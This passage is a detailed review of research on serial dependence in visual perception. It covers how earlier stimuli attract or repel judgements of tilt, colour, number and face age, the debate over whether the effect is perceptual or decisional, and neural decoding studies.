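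A bias toward the previous grating can lower a person's total error. Total error combines the bias with the scatter of the person's answers around their own average, according to total² = bias² + scatter². Someone who ignores the previous grating has no bias and a scatter of 10°. When the two gratings differ by 10°, averaging adds a bias of 3.3° but reduces the scatter to 7.5°, because random errors in the two signals partly cancel out. The total error falls from 10° to 8.2°.

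The formula above gives the weight *w* that minimizes the expected squared error, (1 − *w*)²σ²curr + *w*²σ²prev + *w*²*d*². We get it by differentiating this expression with respect to *w*, setting the result to zero and solving.

But the formula assumes *d* is known, whereas a person has to judge *d* from the same noisy signals. If all tilts are equally likely and the order is random, the last grating gives no information about the next one, so using it cannot reduce the average error over all trials. Any accuracy gained when two gratings happen to be similar must be lost on other trials. Averaging helps outside the laboratory, where what someone sees is usually the same thing that was there a few seconds ago.

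Averaging the current number of dots with the last one can also reduce error when the numbers are random. The numbers have a limited range, so a pull towards the last one is on average a pull towards the middle of that range. In the 2014 simulations by Cicchini and colleagues, this averaging reduced the total error by about a third.

Some of the model's predictions have held up. People reproduce slanting gratings less consistently than nearly vertical or horizontal ones, and with a stronger bias. The bias is also stronger when people were confident about the previous stimulus, as the model predicts if confident judgements go with a low σprev.

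The model seems to do less well at large differences. It predicts a bias of 1.6° at 60°, almost half the peak. Researchers usually fit their data with the derivative of a Gaussian, which is practically zero at 60° if it peaks at around 14°. Cicchini and colleagues say that both curves fit the data on tilt well, so the data may be too noisy to decide between them. A bigger problem is that a weighted average with a positive weight can only pull answers towards the past.

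### Attraction and repulsion together

Fritsche, Spaak and de Lange (2020), in *A Bayesian and efficient observer model*, showed that earlier stimuli can attract and repel answers at the same time. In their experiment, 23 people reproduced the tilt of random gratings, and the researchers compared each error with each of the 40 gratings before it, going back about three and a half minutes. Only the most recent grating, seen about five seconds earlier, attracted answers. This attraction peaked at 1.66°, when the two gratings differed by 18°. Older gratings repelled answers. The repulsion was strongest, at 1.07°, for the grating four trials back, and lasted for up to 22 trials, or about two minutes.

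The repulsion looks like a weak tilt aftereffect. It was largest at an orientation difference of about 19°, close to the 20° at which the ordinary tilt aftereffect peaks. In an experiment with 24 people, it was about twice as strong when the older grating had been in the same place as the present one (0.81° compared with 0.39°). Attraction to the last grating did not depend on place in this experiment, even when the gratings were 10° of visual angle apart. Most of the other experiments that Manassi and colleagues reviewed found that distance matters.

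Attraction also grew from 1.08° to 1.64° when people had to wait 3.5 seconds before answering. Repulsion grew slightly, but not significantly. When people compared two gratings on the screen instead of reproducing one from memory, they showed only repulsion, which took about 50 seconds to fall by half.

Fritsche and colleagues conclude that the most recent stimulus has both an attractive and a repulsive effect. The attraction is stronger at first and hides the repulsion, but it fades much faster, and after a few trials only the repulsion is left.

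They explain this with a model in which the past acts at two stages. When the visual system registers a new tilt, it devotes most of its limited resources to tilts like those it has met recently, because these are likely to come up again. It therefore registers tilts near the recent ones more precisely than others. This makes the uncertainty about a new tilt lopsided, with a longer tail on the side away from the recent tilts. If the brain averages over all the tilts that could have caused the signal, the longer tail shifts the estimate away from the recent tilts. At the later stage, the brain interprets the signal using an expectation that things stay much the same, which pulls the estimate back towards the recent tilts.

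In the best-fitting version, the expectation had a half-life of four to five seconds, and the influence on the first stage had a half-life of 19 to 40 seconds. A version with only the expectation produced no repulsion, and one with only the first stage produced no attraction to the last grating. On held-back data, the full model's predictions correlated 0.58 with the biases in the main experiment, compared with less than 0.3 for either partial version. People's answers were also less scattered when the last two gratings were similar, but a weighted average predicts this too, so it does not favour the new model.

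Under some conditions, attraction reaches back much further than one trial. Harris, Gliksberg and Sagi (2012) trained 50 people on a difficult visual task for eight days. A target of three diagonal lines appeared for a hundredth of a second against a background of horizontal lines, and people had to say whether the target was vertical or horizontal. More than 200,000 trials from this experiment show a strong pull towards earlier targets. When a barely visible target followed a clear one, people were about 15 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the two matched, and about 15 points less likely if they differed. The combined influence of the last ten targets was about 40 points, but it dropped to about five when the present target was easy to see, as the weighted average would predict.

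When the target always appeared in the same place, judgments were pulled toward targets from up to four trials earlier. The pull went back eight or nine trials when the target switched between two places, or when trials without a target came in between. These conditions probably cause less adaptation, so there may have been less repulsion to cancel the pull. It was still there after eight days of practice, although earlier targets did not predict the present one. People with a stronger pull from targets four to six trials back did better when the target moved to a new place, although the correlation was modest (0.37). These people may have been learning something more general about the task, with the pull as a side effect.

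### A face that grows older

In most of these experiments, people complete hundreds of trials, so they know what they will have to judge and may develop habits of answering. Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, avoided this by giving each person only one trial. They recruited people online and told them to watch a face until a blue frame appeared, then answer a question about the face.

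One group watched a 30-second film of a young face gradually growing old, overlaid with flickering visual noise. The old face then stayed on the screen for five seconds in a blue frame, and people typed in its age. Their average answer was 20.2 years, compared with 25.5 in a group who saw the same old face without the film. When the film ran the other way, people rated the young face at the end as 18.4 years old, compared with 13 without the film. In both cases, the film shifted the average rating toward the age of the face at its start. Each group had about 45 people.

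The film shifted ratings by 28 per cent of the age gap between the young and old faces when there was no visual noise, by 42 per cent with heavy noise throughout, and by 48 per cent when the noise increased during the film. This fits the weighted average, because noise makes the present signal less reliable, and increasing noise leaves the earlier part of the film relatively clear. The film still shifted the ratings when people waited 5, 10 or 15 seconds between the film and the face.

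Ordinary face adaptation can't explain the result, because it would have pushed the ratings the other way. Another possible explanation is central tendency, the habit of avoiding extreme answers. Someone who has seen a range of ages might rate any face closer to the middle of that range, which would make old faces seem younger and young faces older. Manassi and Whitney tested this with a middle-aged face, which people rated as 20.5 years old without a film. They rated it as 19.1 after a film that started with the young face and ended with the middle-aged one, and as 22.1 after a film that started with the old face. Central tendency can't explain both shifts, because it would only pull ratings toward the middle.

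They also made films that had the same first and last faces as the gradual film but changed in six, four or two steps. The shift was smaller with fewer steps, so the range of ages alone does not explain it. In another experiment, they followed the ageing film with faces of various ages. A face that people rated at about 20 without the film looked the same age after it, younger faces looked older, and much older faces hardly changed in apparent age. This again matches serial dependence, which needs the two stimuli to be similar.

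Because each person did only one trial, their answers cannot have been biased towards a previous answer or shaped by strategies learned during the experiment. But the film and the final picture seem to show the same person, so someone who has watched the face for half a minute might answer with an overall impression of its age.

### A couch that changes colour

In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) acknowledge that people might unknowingly average over a whole film. They add that the stepped films do not rule this out, because a sudden step could draw attention to the change. They therefore wanted to measure what people see throughout a slow change, not only at the end.

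About 200 online participants watched a cartoon couch slowly change hue for a random time of up to 40 seconds. They did not know that it could change. When it disappeared, they picked its hue from a colour wheel. Because the couch stopped at a different point for each person, the answers together cover the whole change.

The judged hue followed the real one, but only about two-thirds as fast. On average it was 14° behind on the colour wheel, and it was further behind after longer films. After the longest films, the answers matched the colour the couch had about 13 seconds earlier. A fixed delay in vision would have produced the same lag throughout, and if people had only remembered the couch's starting colour, their answers would not have followed the change. Another 12 people did the task many times in the laboratory, and their answers still lagged, though by less, even though they knew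 the hue would change.

In a second online experiment, with 198 people, the couch stayed on the screen with the question for three seconds, which made it less likely that people were answering from memory or giving an average. There was still a lag of 18°. Afterwards, 155 people (78 per cent) said they had not noticed any change. Failure to see large but gradual changes is known as slow change blindness.

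Frey and Whitney then repeated the experiment, but the couch suddenly turned into a boat of the same hue when the question appeared. The 185 participants were only about 6° behind on average, and the lag no longer grew reliably with the length of the film. If people had a general tendency to choose colours near the first one they saw, they should have done the same for the boat. Serial dependence, however, is known to weaken when one object replaces another.

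It is less clear that serial dependence kept people from noticing the change. The 155 people who noticed nothing chose hues that did not reliably follow the couch's real hue and were heavily influenced by its starting colour. Each moment's percept may have blended with the one before. But people may instead have formed an impression of the couch early on and never updated it, in which case the boat would have made them look afresh because it was a new object. Frey and Whitney argue that people who had stopped paying attention would have looked at the couch again when the question appeared, and would then have given the right colour. That is a good reply if they were inattentive, but less so if they were attentive and thought they already knew the couch's colour.

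## Does serial dependence change how things look, or only what people report?

The attraction that Fischer and Whitney found may be a change in the percept, or it may arise later, while the person holds the grating in memory or decides on an answer. Whitney, Burr and Cicchini think the percept changes. Fritsche, de Lange and Pascucci have argued for a later origin, though they don't all mean the same thing by "later".

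If serial dependence arises only in memory or in choosing an answer, it isn't a case of one stimulus producing two different percepts, and the argument against the input-only claim has to rest on other effects, such as aftereffects. Ordinary reproduction data can't show whether this is so, because reproducing a stimulus also tests memory.

### Repeating the last answer

The simplest alternative to a changed percept is that people drift towards their last answer. Fischer and Whitney had some evidence against this, since the bias was just as strong after trials on which people gave no answer. Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2017), in *Serial dependencies act directly on perception*, tested it by having people reproduce the mirror image of the grating on every second trial, so that a grating leaning 20° to the right called for a setting 20° to the left. After such a trial, a pull towards the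 last setting would have shifted the next answer to the left, but the errors were to the right, towards the last grating.

Feigin, Baror and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices*, tested whether earlier answers or earlier finger movements bias later judgements. People saw a run of about five circles and said whether each was left or right of the centre of the screen. In a biased run, each circle had about an 84 per cent chance of being on the favoured side. People then judged a test circle, and their answers leaned towards the side where most of the earlier circles had been, even when they used the up and down keys for the run and the left and right keys for the test. In another condition, people used the left and right keys to judge the colour of the earlier circles, and one colour appeared far more often than the other. Pressing mostly "left"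 for colour had no substantial effect on whether they then judged the test circle to be left or right of centre.

So the bias does not come from the hand. But someone who gives a mirror-image answer must first judge the tilt, and that judgement could carry over instead. In another of Feigin's conditions, the earlier circles lay mostly on one side but people had to judge only their colour, and their positions no longer biased the answer about the test circle. People had presumably seen where the earlier circles were but had not made a choice about it, which suggests that the judgement is what carries over.

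A defender of the perceptual explanation can reply that judging colour takes attention away from position. In one condition, Fischer and Whitney had shown eight stimuli at once with a cue indicating which to report, and only the cued one attracted the next answer. But attending to a feature and judging it nearly always go together, so this reply is hard to test.

### Comparing two gratings

People can judge which of two gratings is more clockwise without holding a tilt in memory for long or setting a bar to match it. Fischer and Whitney (2014) used this kind of comparison and found attraction, though in only a few people. Fritsche, Mostert and de Lange (2017) repeated the experiment with more people and found only repulsion, as Bliss, Sun and D'Esposito (2017) recount in *Serial dependence is absent at the time of perception*. That result started most of the present dispute.

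Fritsche, Mostert and de Lange also asked people whether two gratings looked the same or different. The share of "same" answers forms a bell-shaped curve as the difference between the gratings varies, and the curve peaks at the difference where they look equal. A general tendency to say "same" makes the curve taller without moving its peak. If an earlier grating changed how one of the two looked, the peak should move, but Fritsche and colleagues reported that it did not.

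Cicchini and colleagues replied in their 2017 paper that the earlier gratings had differed too much from the test gratings, by 20°, because serial dependence is strongest between similar stimuli. When they repeated the experiment with smaller differences, the peak did move, and the attraction was as strong as when people had to judge the tilt itself.

The new result is more convincing than the explanation of the old one. If the attraction follows the usual derivative of a Gaussian and peaks at a difference of 15°, 90 per cent of the peak should remain at 20°. If it peaks at 10°, about 45 per cent should remain. A 20° difference alone would therefore have weakened the attraction without removing it. But the ordinary tilt aftereffect is also largest at roughly 20°, so repulsion may have cancelled the remaining attraction. At smaller differences, the repulsion would be weaker and the attraction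 could show. This would reconcile the two experiments, and it would mean that attraction affects judgements of whether two things look alike, as well as reproductions from memory.

### Waiting before answering

Bliss and colleagues varied how long people had to remember a mark's position. The mark appeared briefly, and after 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 seconds people moved a mouse cursor to where it had been. Nothing covered the position after the mark disappeared, so with no delay people could answer while the visual signal was still fresh. The researchers measured the bias from the lowest to the highest point of the fitted curve, which gives numbers about twice as large as the peaks quoted for other experiments.

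With no delay, answers were repelled from the previous position by 1.72° on this measure. They were attracted toward it by 0.85° after one second and by 3.37° after six seconds. The attraction at ten seconds was 2.86°, not reliably different from that at six. Bliss and colleagues concluded that attraction arises in working memory, the short-term store that keeps a few things available, and that only repulsion is present at the time of perception.

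Park (2025), in *Process dynamics of serial biases in visual perception and working memory processes*, found the same change with colour. In one task, 20 people matched the colour of a square on a colour wheel while the square stayed in view. Their matches were shifted 0.81° away from the previous colour. In another task, the square appeared for a fifth of a second, then a patterned mask replaced it, and people reported the colour immediately. These reports were shifted 1.65° towards the previous colour. A second later, they reported the same colour again on a rotated wheel, and the shift towards the previous colour was 6.16°. Some of that increase may come from the first report, since people may have remembered their slightly wrong answer and started the second attempt from it.

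Cicchini and colleagues point out in their review that delayed answers are also more variable. On the weighted-average model, that alone should make the attraction grow with delay, even if nothing special happens in memory. The data on location support this explanation up to six seconds, since people's answers became more scattered as the wait grew longer. Answers kept getting more scattered between six and ten seconds, but the attraction didn't grow. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because the previous mark was also four seconds further in the past at the longer delay, and its influence may have faded.

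The repulsion at zero delay is harder to explain this way, since a weighted average can only attract. The model needs a separate source of repulsion, and its supporters accept that adaptation provides one. They then have to argue that attraction is already present while the stimulus is in view, but that adaptation hides it. Cicchini and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Manassi and others in which faint stimuli, which should cause less adaptation, produced attraction even with rapid presentations.

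Chen, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Post-perceptual decision determines the direction of serial dependence in visual perception*, briefly showed people a cloud of dots, some of which moved in a common direction, and had them reproduce that direction with a mouse. When few dots moved together, the answers were attracted to the previous direction. As more dots moved together, the attraction shrank and finally turned into repulsion. In both cases, the mouse path began with a strong bias away from the previous direction, and this bias became much smaller before the person finished answering. Chen and colleagues think that adaptation repels every signal at first and a later decision process corrects for this, overcorrecting when the signal is poor.

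The early part of a mouse movement does not directly show what a person saw, because a hand can start in a direction that the person would not say they saw. But the time course agrees with the results for location and colour, and together they show that the amount of attraction in an answer depends heavily on when and how the experimenter asks for it. The 2.2° median from reproduction experiments on tilt is probably larger than any change in how the gratings looked.

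### Changes in what people can find and detect

Some experimenters have looked for an effect of the previous tilt in tasks that don't involve reproducing a tilt. In *Serial dependence alters perceived object appearance*, Collins (2020) used a visual search in which all the gratings but one had the same tilt, and the odd one differed by 5° in either direction. Suppose the others are upright and the odd one leans 5° to the right. If the previous odd grating leaned further to the right, a pull towards it would make the present one seem to lean more than 5°, so it should stand out better. If the previous one leaned to the left, the pull would make the present one seem closer to upright, so it should be harder to tell apart from the others.

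Performance did improve when the previous target was tilted away from the present distractors (the gratings that all matched), and it fell when that target was tilted towards them. Collins measured performance with *d*′, a signal detection statistic for how well someone distinguishes two kinds of stimulus, whatever criterion they use. A simple bias towards one answer should not change *d*′.

The pull must have been stronger for the odd grating than for its neighbours, or they would all have shifted together and the 5° gap would have stayed the same. Cicchini and colleagues therefore call the effect local. Alternatively, someone who has just found a right-leaning grating may attend more readily to other right-leaning ones, which would improve search without changing how far the grating seemed to lean.

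Murai and Whitney (2021), in *Serial dependence revealed in history-dependent perceptual templates*, went further by not asking people to report orientation. People first saw a clear grating, the inducer, tilted 15° to one side of vertical. They then looked for a very faint grating hidden in random visual noise and said only whether they had seen it. The noise differed on every trial, and some patterns happened to resemble what a person's visual system responds to, which made that person more likely to report a grating. The experimenters averaged the noise from the "seen" trials and subtracted the average from the other trials to reconstruct a template, the pattern that best triggers detection.

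The template contained the faint grating and also a trace of the inducer. Cicchini and colleagues regard this as very strong evidence that serial dependence acts on early sensory processing, because simple detection is supposed to depend mainly on early visual areas. The result shows that the earlier grating affects whether people detect something, even when tilt is irrelevant to the answer. It is less clear that it shows the stage at which this happens. A template recovered from yes-or-no answers reflects all the processing between the eye and the answer, including how much weight the person's decision gives to each part of the signal. If the inducer's tilt had influenced only those weights, the template would look much the same.

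### Before or after an illusion

*Perceptual history propagates down to early levels of sensory analysis* (Cicchini, Benedetto and Burr, 2021) reports the best attempt to find out at which stage of processing the past has its effect. The study used an illusion in which four tilted gratings placed around a central one make it seem to lean the other way. The surrounding gratings differed in tilt from the central one by 15°, which changed its reported tilt by about 13°. These illusory trials alternated irregularly with plain trials, in which patches of random noise surrounded the central grating. On every trial, the 19 participants reproduced the central grating's tilt.

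The design relies on the fact that serial dependence disappears when two successive gratings have the same orientation. For example, an upright grating might look tilted 13° to the left because of what surrounds it, and a plain grating might follow. If serial dependence comes from the first grating's physical orientation, it should disappear when the plain grating is upright, whereas if it comes from the tilt the person saw, it should disappear when the plain grating is tilted 13° to the left.

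The no-bias point moved with the illusion. It was 11.2° away from a physical match for one direction of illusion and 8.2° for the other, with a standard error of 3.7° each. People who had a stronger illusion also had a larger shift. The pull therefore comes from something close to the tilt that people had seen, or at least reported.

In the reverse order, the plain grating came first and the illusory one second. The surrounding gratings shifted people's answers about the second grating by about 13°, as expected. If the plain grating's influence acted after the illusion had taken hold, the no-bias point should again have moved by about 13°. It stayed near the physical match, at 1.5° and 3.3° for the two directions, with standard errors of about 3°. In this order, the strength of a person's illusion had no detectable relation to the shift in the no-bias point.

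So the tilt as the person saw it carries over, but it seems to act on a signal that the illusion has not yet altered. A late decision process that worked only on the tilt as seen would have given the wrong no-bias point in the second order. Physiologists believe this illusion arises in the first two areas of the visual cortex. Cicchini and colleagues conclude that a high-level expectation feeds back to a very early stage of vision.

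They say the results are consistent with feedback but do not prove it. The past and the surrounding gratings might act on the same signal in parallel, with their effects added at the end, which would produce the same curves. In that case the experiment would not show that the pull had changed the percept before the illusion did. People also answered by reproduction in the main experiment, so it shares the usual weakness of that method. Still, anyone who places serial dependence entirely in memory has to explain why the pull would depend on the difference between the last tilt and the physical tilt of a grating that the person saw as leaning 13° further.

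### Attraction between unlike things

In *Serial dependence does not originate from low-level visual processing*, Ceylan, Herzog and Pascucci (2021) mixed thin-striped gratings with thick-striped ones in one experiment, and gratings with dot patterns that had a tilted axis in another. Answers leaned towards the previous tilt even though the two stimuli looked clearly different. One might not expect this if the purpose of serial dependence were to keep one object looking stable, and Ceylan and colleagues took it as an argument against any perceptual account.

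Transfer between gratings and dots shows that what carries over is abstract, but it leaves open whether this changes how the next stimulus looks. Cicchini and colleagues use the distinction from the illusion experiment to argue that an expectation about tilt in general could arise from either kind of stimulus and then act early in vision on whatever comes next. The transfer is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain smooths the appearance of single objects, and with the opposite finding that a couch lost most of its colour lag when it turned into a boat. Perhaps similarity matters less in a laboratory task where people judge tilt hundreds of times in a row than in a single look at one object.

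### The last stimulus and the last answer

Pascucci, Mancuso and colleagues (2019, *Laws of concatenated perception*) found that the tilt people had reported predicted their next error better than the tilt they had been shown. Ten people reproduced the tilt of gratings shown to one side of where they were looking. A model based on the previous answer predicted new data better than one based on the previous grating in 98.6 per cent of comparisons. With another ten people and gratings in the centre of vision, it did so in 75.7 per cent.

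This can also support a change in perception, though it looks like strong evidence for a bias in deciding. An answer differs from the true tilt partly because the person saw the grating slightly wrongly, so the answer is a better guide than the grating itself to what the person saw. If past percepts attract present ones, the past answer should predict the present error better than the past grating does. In Cicchini and colleagues' illusion experiment, the next answer was indeed drawn towards the tilt people had perceived.

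When Pascucci and colleagues explicitly told people not to report a grating, people's next answers were repelled from its tilt instead of attracted to it. Participants in Fischer and Whitney's study had also skipped some answers, but they had not been told to withhold them, so they may have judged the tilt anyway. In another experiment by Pascucci and colleagues, people watched a sequence of gratings, usually six, and reported only the last one. Their answers were still attracted to the tilt they had most recently reported, despite the unreported gratings they had seen since.

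Sadil, Cowell and Huber (2023), in *The push–pull of serial dependence effects*, warn that telling people to ignore a stimulus also changes how much attention they pay to it, and attention is thought to affect attraction. They instead tried to separate the effects of the last stimulus and the last answer statistically. The last answer is normally close to the last stimulus, so a pull towards the answer and a push away from the stimulus mostly cancel. But an error sometimes puts the answer on the other side of the next grating's orientation. Suppose the last grating was clockwise of the present one, but the person reported an orientation anticlockwise of the present one. Repulsion from the last grating and attraction to the last report would both push the present answer anticlockwise, so the error in that answer should be large.

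Errors of this kind are uncommon, so the method needs an estimated 10,000 trials or more. The study used 24,240 trials from 16 people, who judged faint gratings, each shown for a fifth of a second in noise. An analysis that considered only the previous grating found no effect. When the analysis also included the previous answer, it found attraction to that answer and repulsion from the previous grating. Four older datasets, including one of Fischer and Whitney's, gave consistent results, though only one of them was informative enough to separate the two influences. None of the five datasets showed reliable attraction to the previous grating once the previous answer was taken into account.

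It is still unclear what the previous answer represents. Sadil and colleagues list several possibilities, including a habit of repeating decisions, a change in how much evidence people want before they answer, and a lasting effect of the previous percept, which the answer only measures. Their analysis cannot distinguish between these, but it does rule out, at least for the two informative data sets, that the previous physical grating itself attracts the next answer.

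In *The role of secondary features in serial dependence*, people saw a sequence of coloured gratings before reporting the tilt of one. Their answers were biased by gratings of the relevant colour within the same sequence, and also by the tilt they had reported on the previous trial, whatever its colour. The first bias may come from the stimuli and the second from the reports, in which case attraction has more than one cause.

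### Coins

Another argument for the late explanation comes from monetary value, which people can't see. Estimating the value of a handful of coins requires knowing what each coin is worth, so a purely visual process should not bias the estimate. In *Impact of past answer on serial dependence in numerosity perception*, people estimated either the number of coins on a screen or their total value, and both estimates leaned towards the previous trial. Here too, the last answer attracted the next one and the last stimulus repelled it.

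Demczuk, Clarke and Yousif (2026), in *Serial dependence is a decision-level process, not a perceptual one*, compared number and coin value in four tasks. In two tasks people gave estimates, either with or without feedback. In the other two they chose between two displays that appeared either one after the other or at the same time. Estimates of both number and value were biased. Choices about value showed no significant bias in either task. Choices about number were biased when the displays appeared one after the other but not when they appeared together, and the effects were much stronger in estimation than in choice.

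The result for value shows that people's estimates can lean towards the last trial without any change in how things look. So a bias in estimates of number or tilt is, by itself, poor evidence that the percept changed. Number may still have a perceptual bias, though. Choosing between successive displays ought to be the task closest to perception, and it showed an effect for number but not for value. We would expect this if a small perceptual effect on number added to a larger bias that affects estimates of any kind.

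The missing effect with simultaneous displays also isn't much of a problem for the view that serial dependence changes how things look. If an earlier crowd of dots makes later displays look more numerous, it could do so for both displays on the screen, and the person would still pick the same one.

Manassi and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed operational definition of serial dependence. The coin experiments illustrate the problem. Estimates of money and the apparent tilt of a stimulus both shift towards the previous trial, but it isn't obvious that the two shifts are the same phenomenon.

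### The El Greco test

The reasoning about simultaneous displays is named after El Greco, who painted unusually elongated figures. An eye defect that made everything look stretched, which people once suggested he had, wouldn't explain them. The canvas would have looked stretched to him too, so he would have had to paint figures of normal proportions to match what he saw. A distortion that affects both the thing being judged and the means of reporting it should cancel out.

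Tiurina, Markov and Pascucci (2024), in *Applying El Greco Fallacy to Serial Dependence*, tested whether serial dependence changes how things look. On each trial, people saw a target grating followed by a test grating, which was either identical or rotated by 8°, and said whether the two had the same tilt. If the previous trial changed how gratings look, it should have changed both, and identical gratings should still have looked identical. Instead, people tended to judge the tilt to be the same when the test grating was rotated towards the previous trial's target. The bias was consistent in a second experiment that varied the test grating's timing and position. Tiurina and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and conclude that serial dependence extends beyond early vision.

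This method assumes that the previous trial biases both gratings equally, which is doubtful. By the time the test grating appears, the previous trial is older and people have seen the target since. The previous trial could therefore change how the target looks much more than how the test looks, and people would then accept a test rotated towards the previous orientation as a match, as they did.

The same issue comes up in ordinary reproduction, where people set a visible bar to match a grating. On the weighted-average model, the past hardly changes the appearance of a steady bar that people can study for as long as they like. In the earlier example, the grating has a noise of 10° and is pulled by 3.3° towards another one 10° away. If the bar has a noise of 2°, its weight for the past is 4 / (100 + 4 + 100), or 0.02, and it is pulled by 0.2°. Nearly all of the grating's shift would remain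 in the answer, and it would be a real change in appearance. An El Greco test would be decisive only if both stimuli were equally noisy and had the same recent past, as two gratings shown side by side would. But a bias in choosing an answer may then cancel as well, so the test can expose a late bias more easily than it can prove an early one.

### A push in vision and a pull in deciding

The two-stage view, as in the model of Fritsche, Spaak and de Lange, combines most of these findings. Pascucci and colleagues proposed a more mechanistic version, in which a decision weights and combines signals from many sensory channels. The channels that mattered for the last decision keep some extra weight for a while.

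The three-channel example used for the tilt aftereffect shows how this could work. Suppose the person has just seen a line at +15°, and brief adaptation has cut the +15° channel's response to a vertical line by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45. If the person made no decision about that line, the weights are equal:

(−15 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 15 × 0.45) / (0.5 + 1 + 0.45) ≈ −0.4°

This is a small repulsion. If the person did judge the line, let the +15° channel keep 20 per cent of extra weight, so that it now contributes 0.54:

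(−15 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 15 × 0.54) / (0.5 + 1 + 0.54) ≈ +0.3°

Now the answer is attracted to the earlier line. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce what happened when people withheld their answers.

The view accounts well for the repulsion when a person answers at once or matches a colour that is still in view, and for the attraction that builds up afterwards. It also easily explains the transfer from gratings to dots and the bias in coin values, because a decision about tilt or money need not depend on which pattern the information came from. It predicts the push away from the last stimulus and the pull towards the last answer that Sadil and colleagues found. The balance between the two forces could differ from person to person, which would help to explain why small experiments disagree. Of the 38 people Bliss and colleagues tested, 20 showed overall attraction, 7 showed repulsion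 and 11 showed no reliable effect.

The view that serial dependence affects only decisions has more trouble with the second half of the illusion experiment, where earlier stimuli seemed to affect the tilt before the illusion had changed it. It also doesn't easily explain why an earlier grating that was only slightly different shifted which gratings looked equal. A defender could reply that judging "same or different" is also a decision. That is true, but by that standard every behavioural task involves a decision, and the claim would become impossible to test. The search and detection results are less of a problem for this view, since giving extra weight to recently useful channels would probably help people find one tilt rather than another and would show up in the detection template.

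A late process can still affect how things look, which is a more basic problem with framing the question as a choice between perception and decision, as people often do. Pascucci and colleagues say that their account doesn't deny an effect on how stimuli look, and that the pull need not depend on working memory. If the tilt a person consciously sees is the result of the weighted reading of the channels, then extra weight on one channel changes the percept, even though the weighting happens in what they call a decision unit. Evidence that the pull arises after early vision therefore doesn't show that it arises after experience. To show that, we would need a case in which the pull affects only people's answers, as it does with the value of coins.

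For tilt, colour and position, a good deal of the measured attraction seems to arise in memory, because it is missing or reversed when people answer at once and grows while they wait. Memory probably doesn't explain all of it, though, because it can't easily account for the shift in which gratings look equal, the illusion experiment, or the couch whose colour lagged while it was still on the screen. These effects seem clearest when the stimulus is close to what came before and is either faint or slowly changing. When the image is sharp and steady, earlier stimuli are more likely to push the percept away from them, by a degree or so.

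## What do brain recordings show about the trace of the last stimulus?

The two-stage view holds that early vision shifts the perceived stimulus away from the last one and a later stage shifts it back. If this is right, a participant's answer shows only the net effect. Brain recordings follow the response to a stimulus over time, so they might show the two shifts separately, and perhaps also what holds the trace of the last stimulus until the next one appears.

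The main method is decoding, in which a program called a classifier learns which pattern of brain activity goes with which stimulus. Researchers can then test, for example, whether the pattern for a grating tilted at 20° looks more like the pattern for 25° when the previous grating was at 30°. They record the activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates it well but lags several seconds behind it, or with electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which track electrical and magnetic signals by the millisecond but locate their sources poorly.

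### Early signs of a pull

In 2016, St. John-Saaltink and colleagues used fMRI to record activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, while people judged the orientation of faint gratings. People answered half a second after each grating. The study reported that both V1 activity and people's answers were biased toward the orientation of the previous grating.

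Sheehan and Serences (2022), in *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation*, explain why this result is hard to interpret. The gratings had only two orientations, 90° apart. Orientations repeat every 180°, so each was equally far from the other in both directions, and no small shift could count as a shift towards the previous one. Each orientation also required a particular response, so a habit of repeating the last response could have produced the bias in people's answers. And because fMRI is slow, the activity in V1 might have been feedback from higher areas.

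Fornaciai and Park (2018), in *Attractive Serial Dependence in the Absence of an Explicit Task*, recorded brain activity while people looked at clouds of dots without judging them. They found that the previous cloud affected early visual processing. In a separate experiment, people judged the number of dots, and their judgements shifted towards the number in the previous cloud. Fornaciai and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual History Biases Are Predicted by Early Visual-Evoked Activity*, found that activity beginning about 35 to 65 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared carried information about the previous stimulus and predicted the size of the bias. *Investigating Neural Basis of Serial Dependence Using EEG and Ocular Tracking Task* reports that when people followed a moving stimulus with their eyes, researchers could decode the previous direction of motion about 100 milliseconds after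 the new motion began.

So information about the last stimulus is available early in visual processing. This alone doesn't mean that it pulls the representation of the present stimulus toward the last one, because one pattern of activity can carry information about both. Sheehan and Serences could also decode the previous grating from the visual cortex, but in their data the pattern for the present grating shifted away from the previous one.

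### A push while people are looking

Six people each did between 748 and 884 trials of Sheehan and Serences's task in an fMRI scanner. On each trial they saw a grating, waited several seconds, then saw a bar tilted less than 15° from it and judged whether the bar was clockwise or anticlockwise of the grating. Judging by their answers, they remembered the grating's tilt as up to 3.5° closer to that of the previous grating than it was. But the tilt decoded from visual cortex shifted away from the previous grating, by up to 14.5° in an area called V3. This shift appeared in all six people and in every visual area tested.

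The fMRI signal can dip below its normal level for about 25 seconds after a stimulus, which might look like repulsion. Sheehan and Serences still found repulsion after removing the estimated dip from their data. They also found it 30 seconds after the previous grating. In V1 and the neighbouring area V2, they could detect repulsion from gratings up to three back, or about 50 seconds earlier.

The answers and the brain patterns also differed in precision when the last two gratings were similar, with people answering more precisely but the decoded tilts at their least precise. People therefore can't simply be reporting the tilt that a classifier finds in visual cortex.

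Hajonides, van Ede and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple and Dissociable Effects of Sensory History on Working-Memory Performance*, found a similar mismatch with MEG in 20 people. On most of the relevant trials, people saw two gratings for a fifth of a second each, a little under two seconds apart, and a coloured dot on the second showed which one to reproduce. Their answers leaned towards the grating they had reproduced on the previous trial. When they reproduced the second grating, their answers also leaned away from the first. Between 250 and 600 milliseconds after a grating appeared, however, its neural pattern had shifted away from both the grating reproduced on the previous trial and the first grating on the same trial. The early neural shift was therefore in the same direction as the answers for the same-trial grating, but in the opposite direction for the previous-trial grating.

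### A pull during recall

If people see or register the grating as pushed away from the previous one but report it as pulled towards it, the pull must arise between those two stages. Fischer, Kaiser and Bledowski (2024) looked for it using MEG in *A direct neural signature of serial dependence in working memory*, with ten people who each did 1,022 trials. People watched two clouds of moving dots, one red and one green. After a short wait, a cue told them which cloud's direction to report, and their reports were shifted by up to 3.5° towards the direction they had reported on the previous trial.

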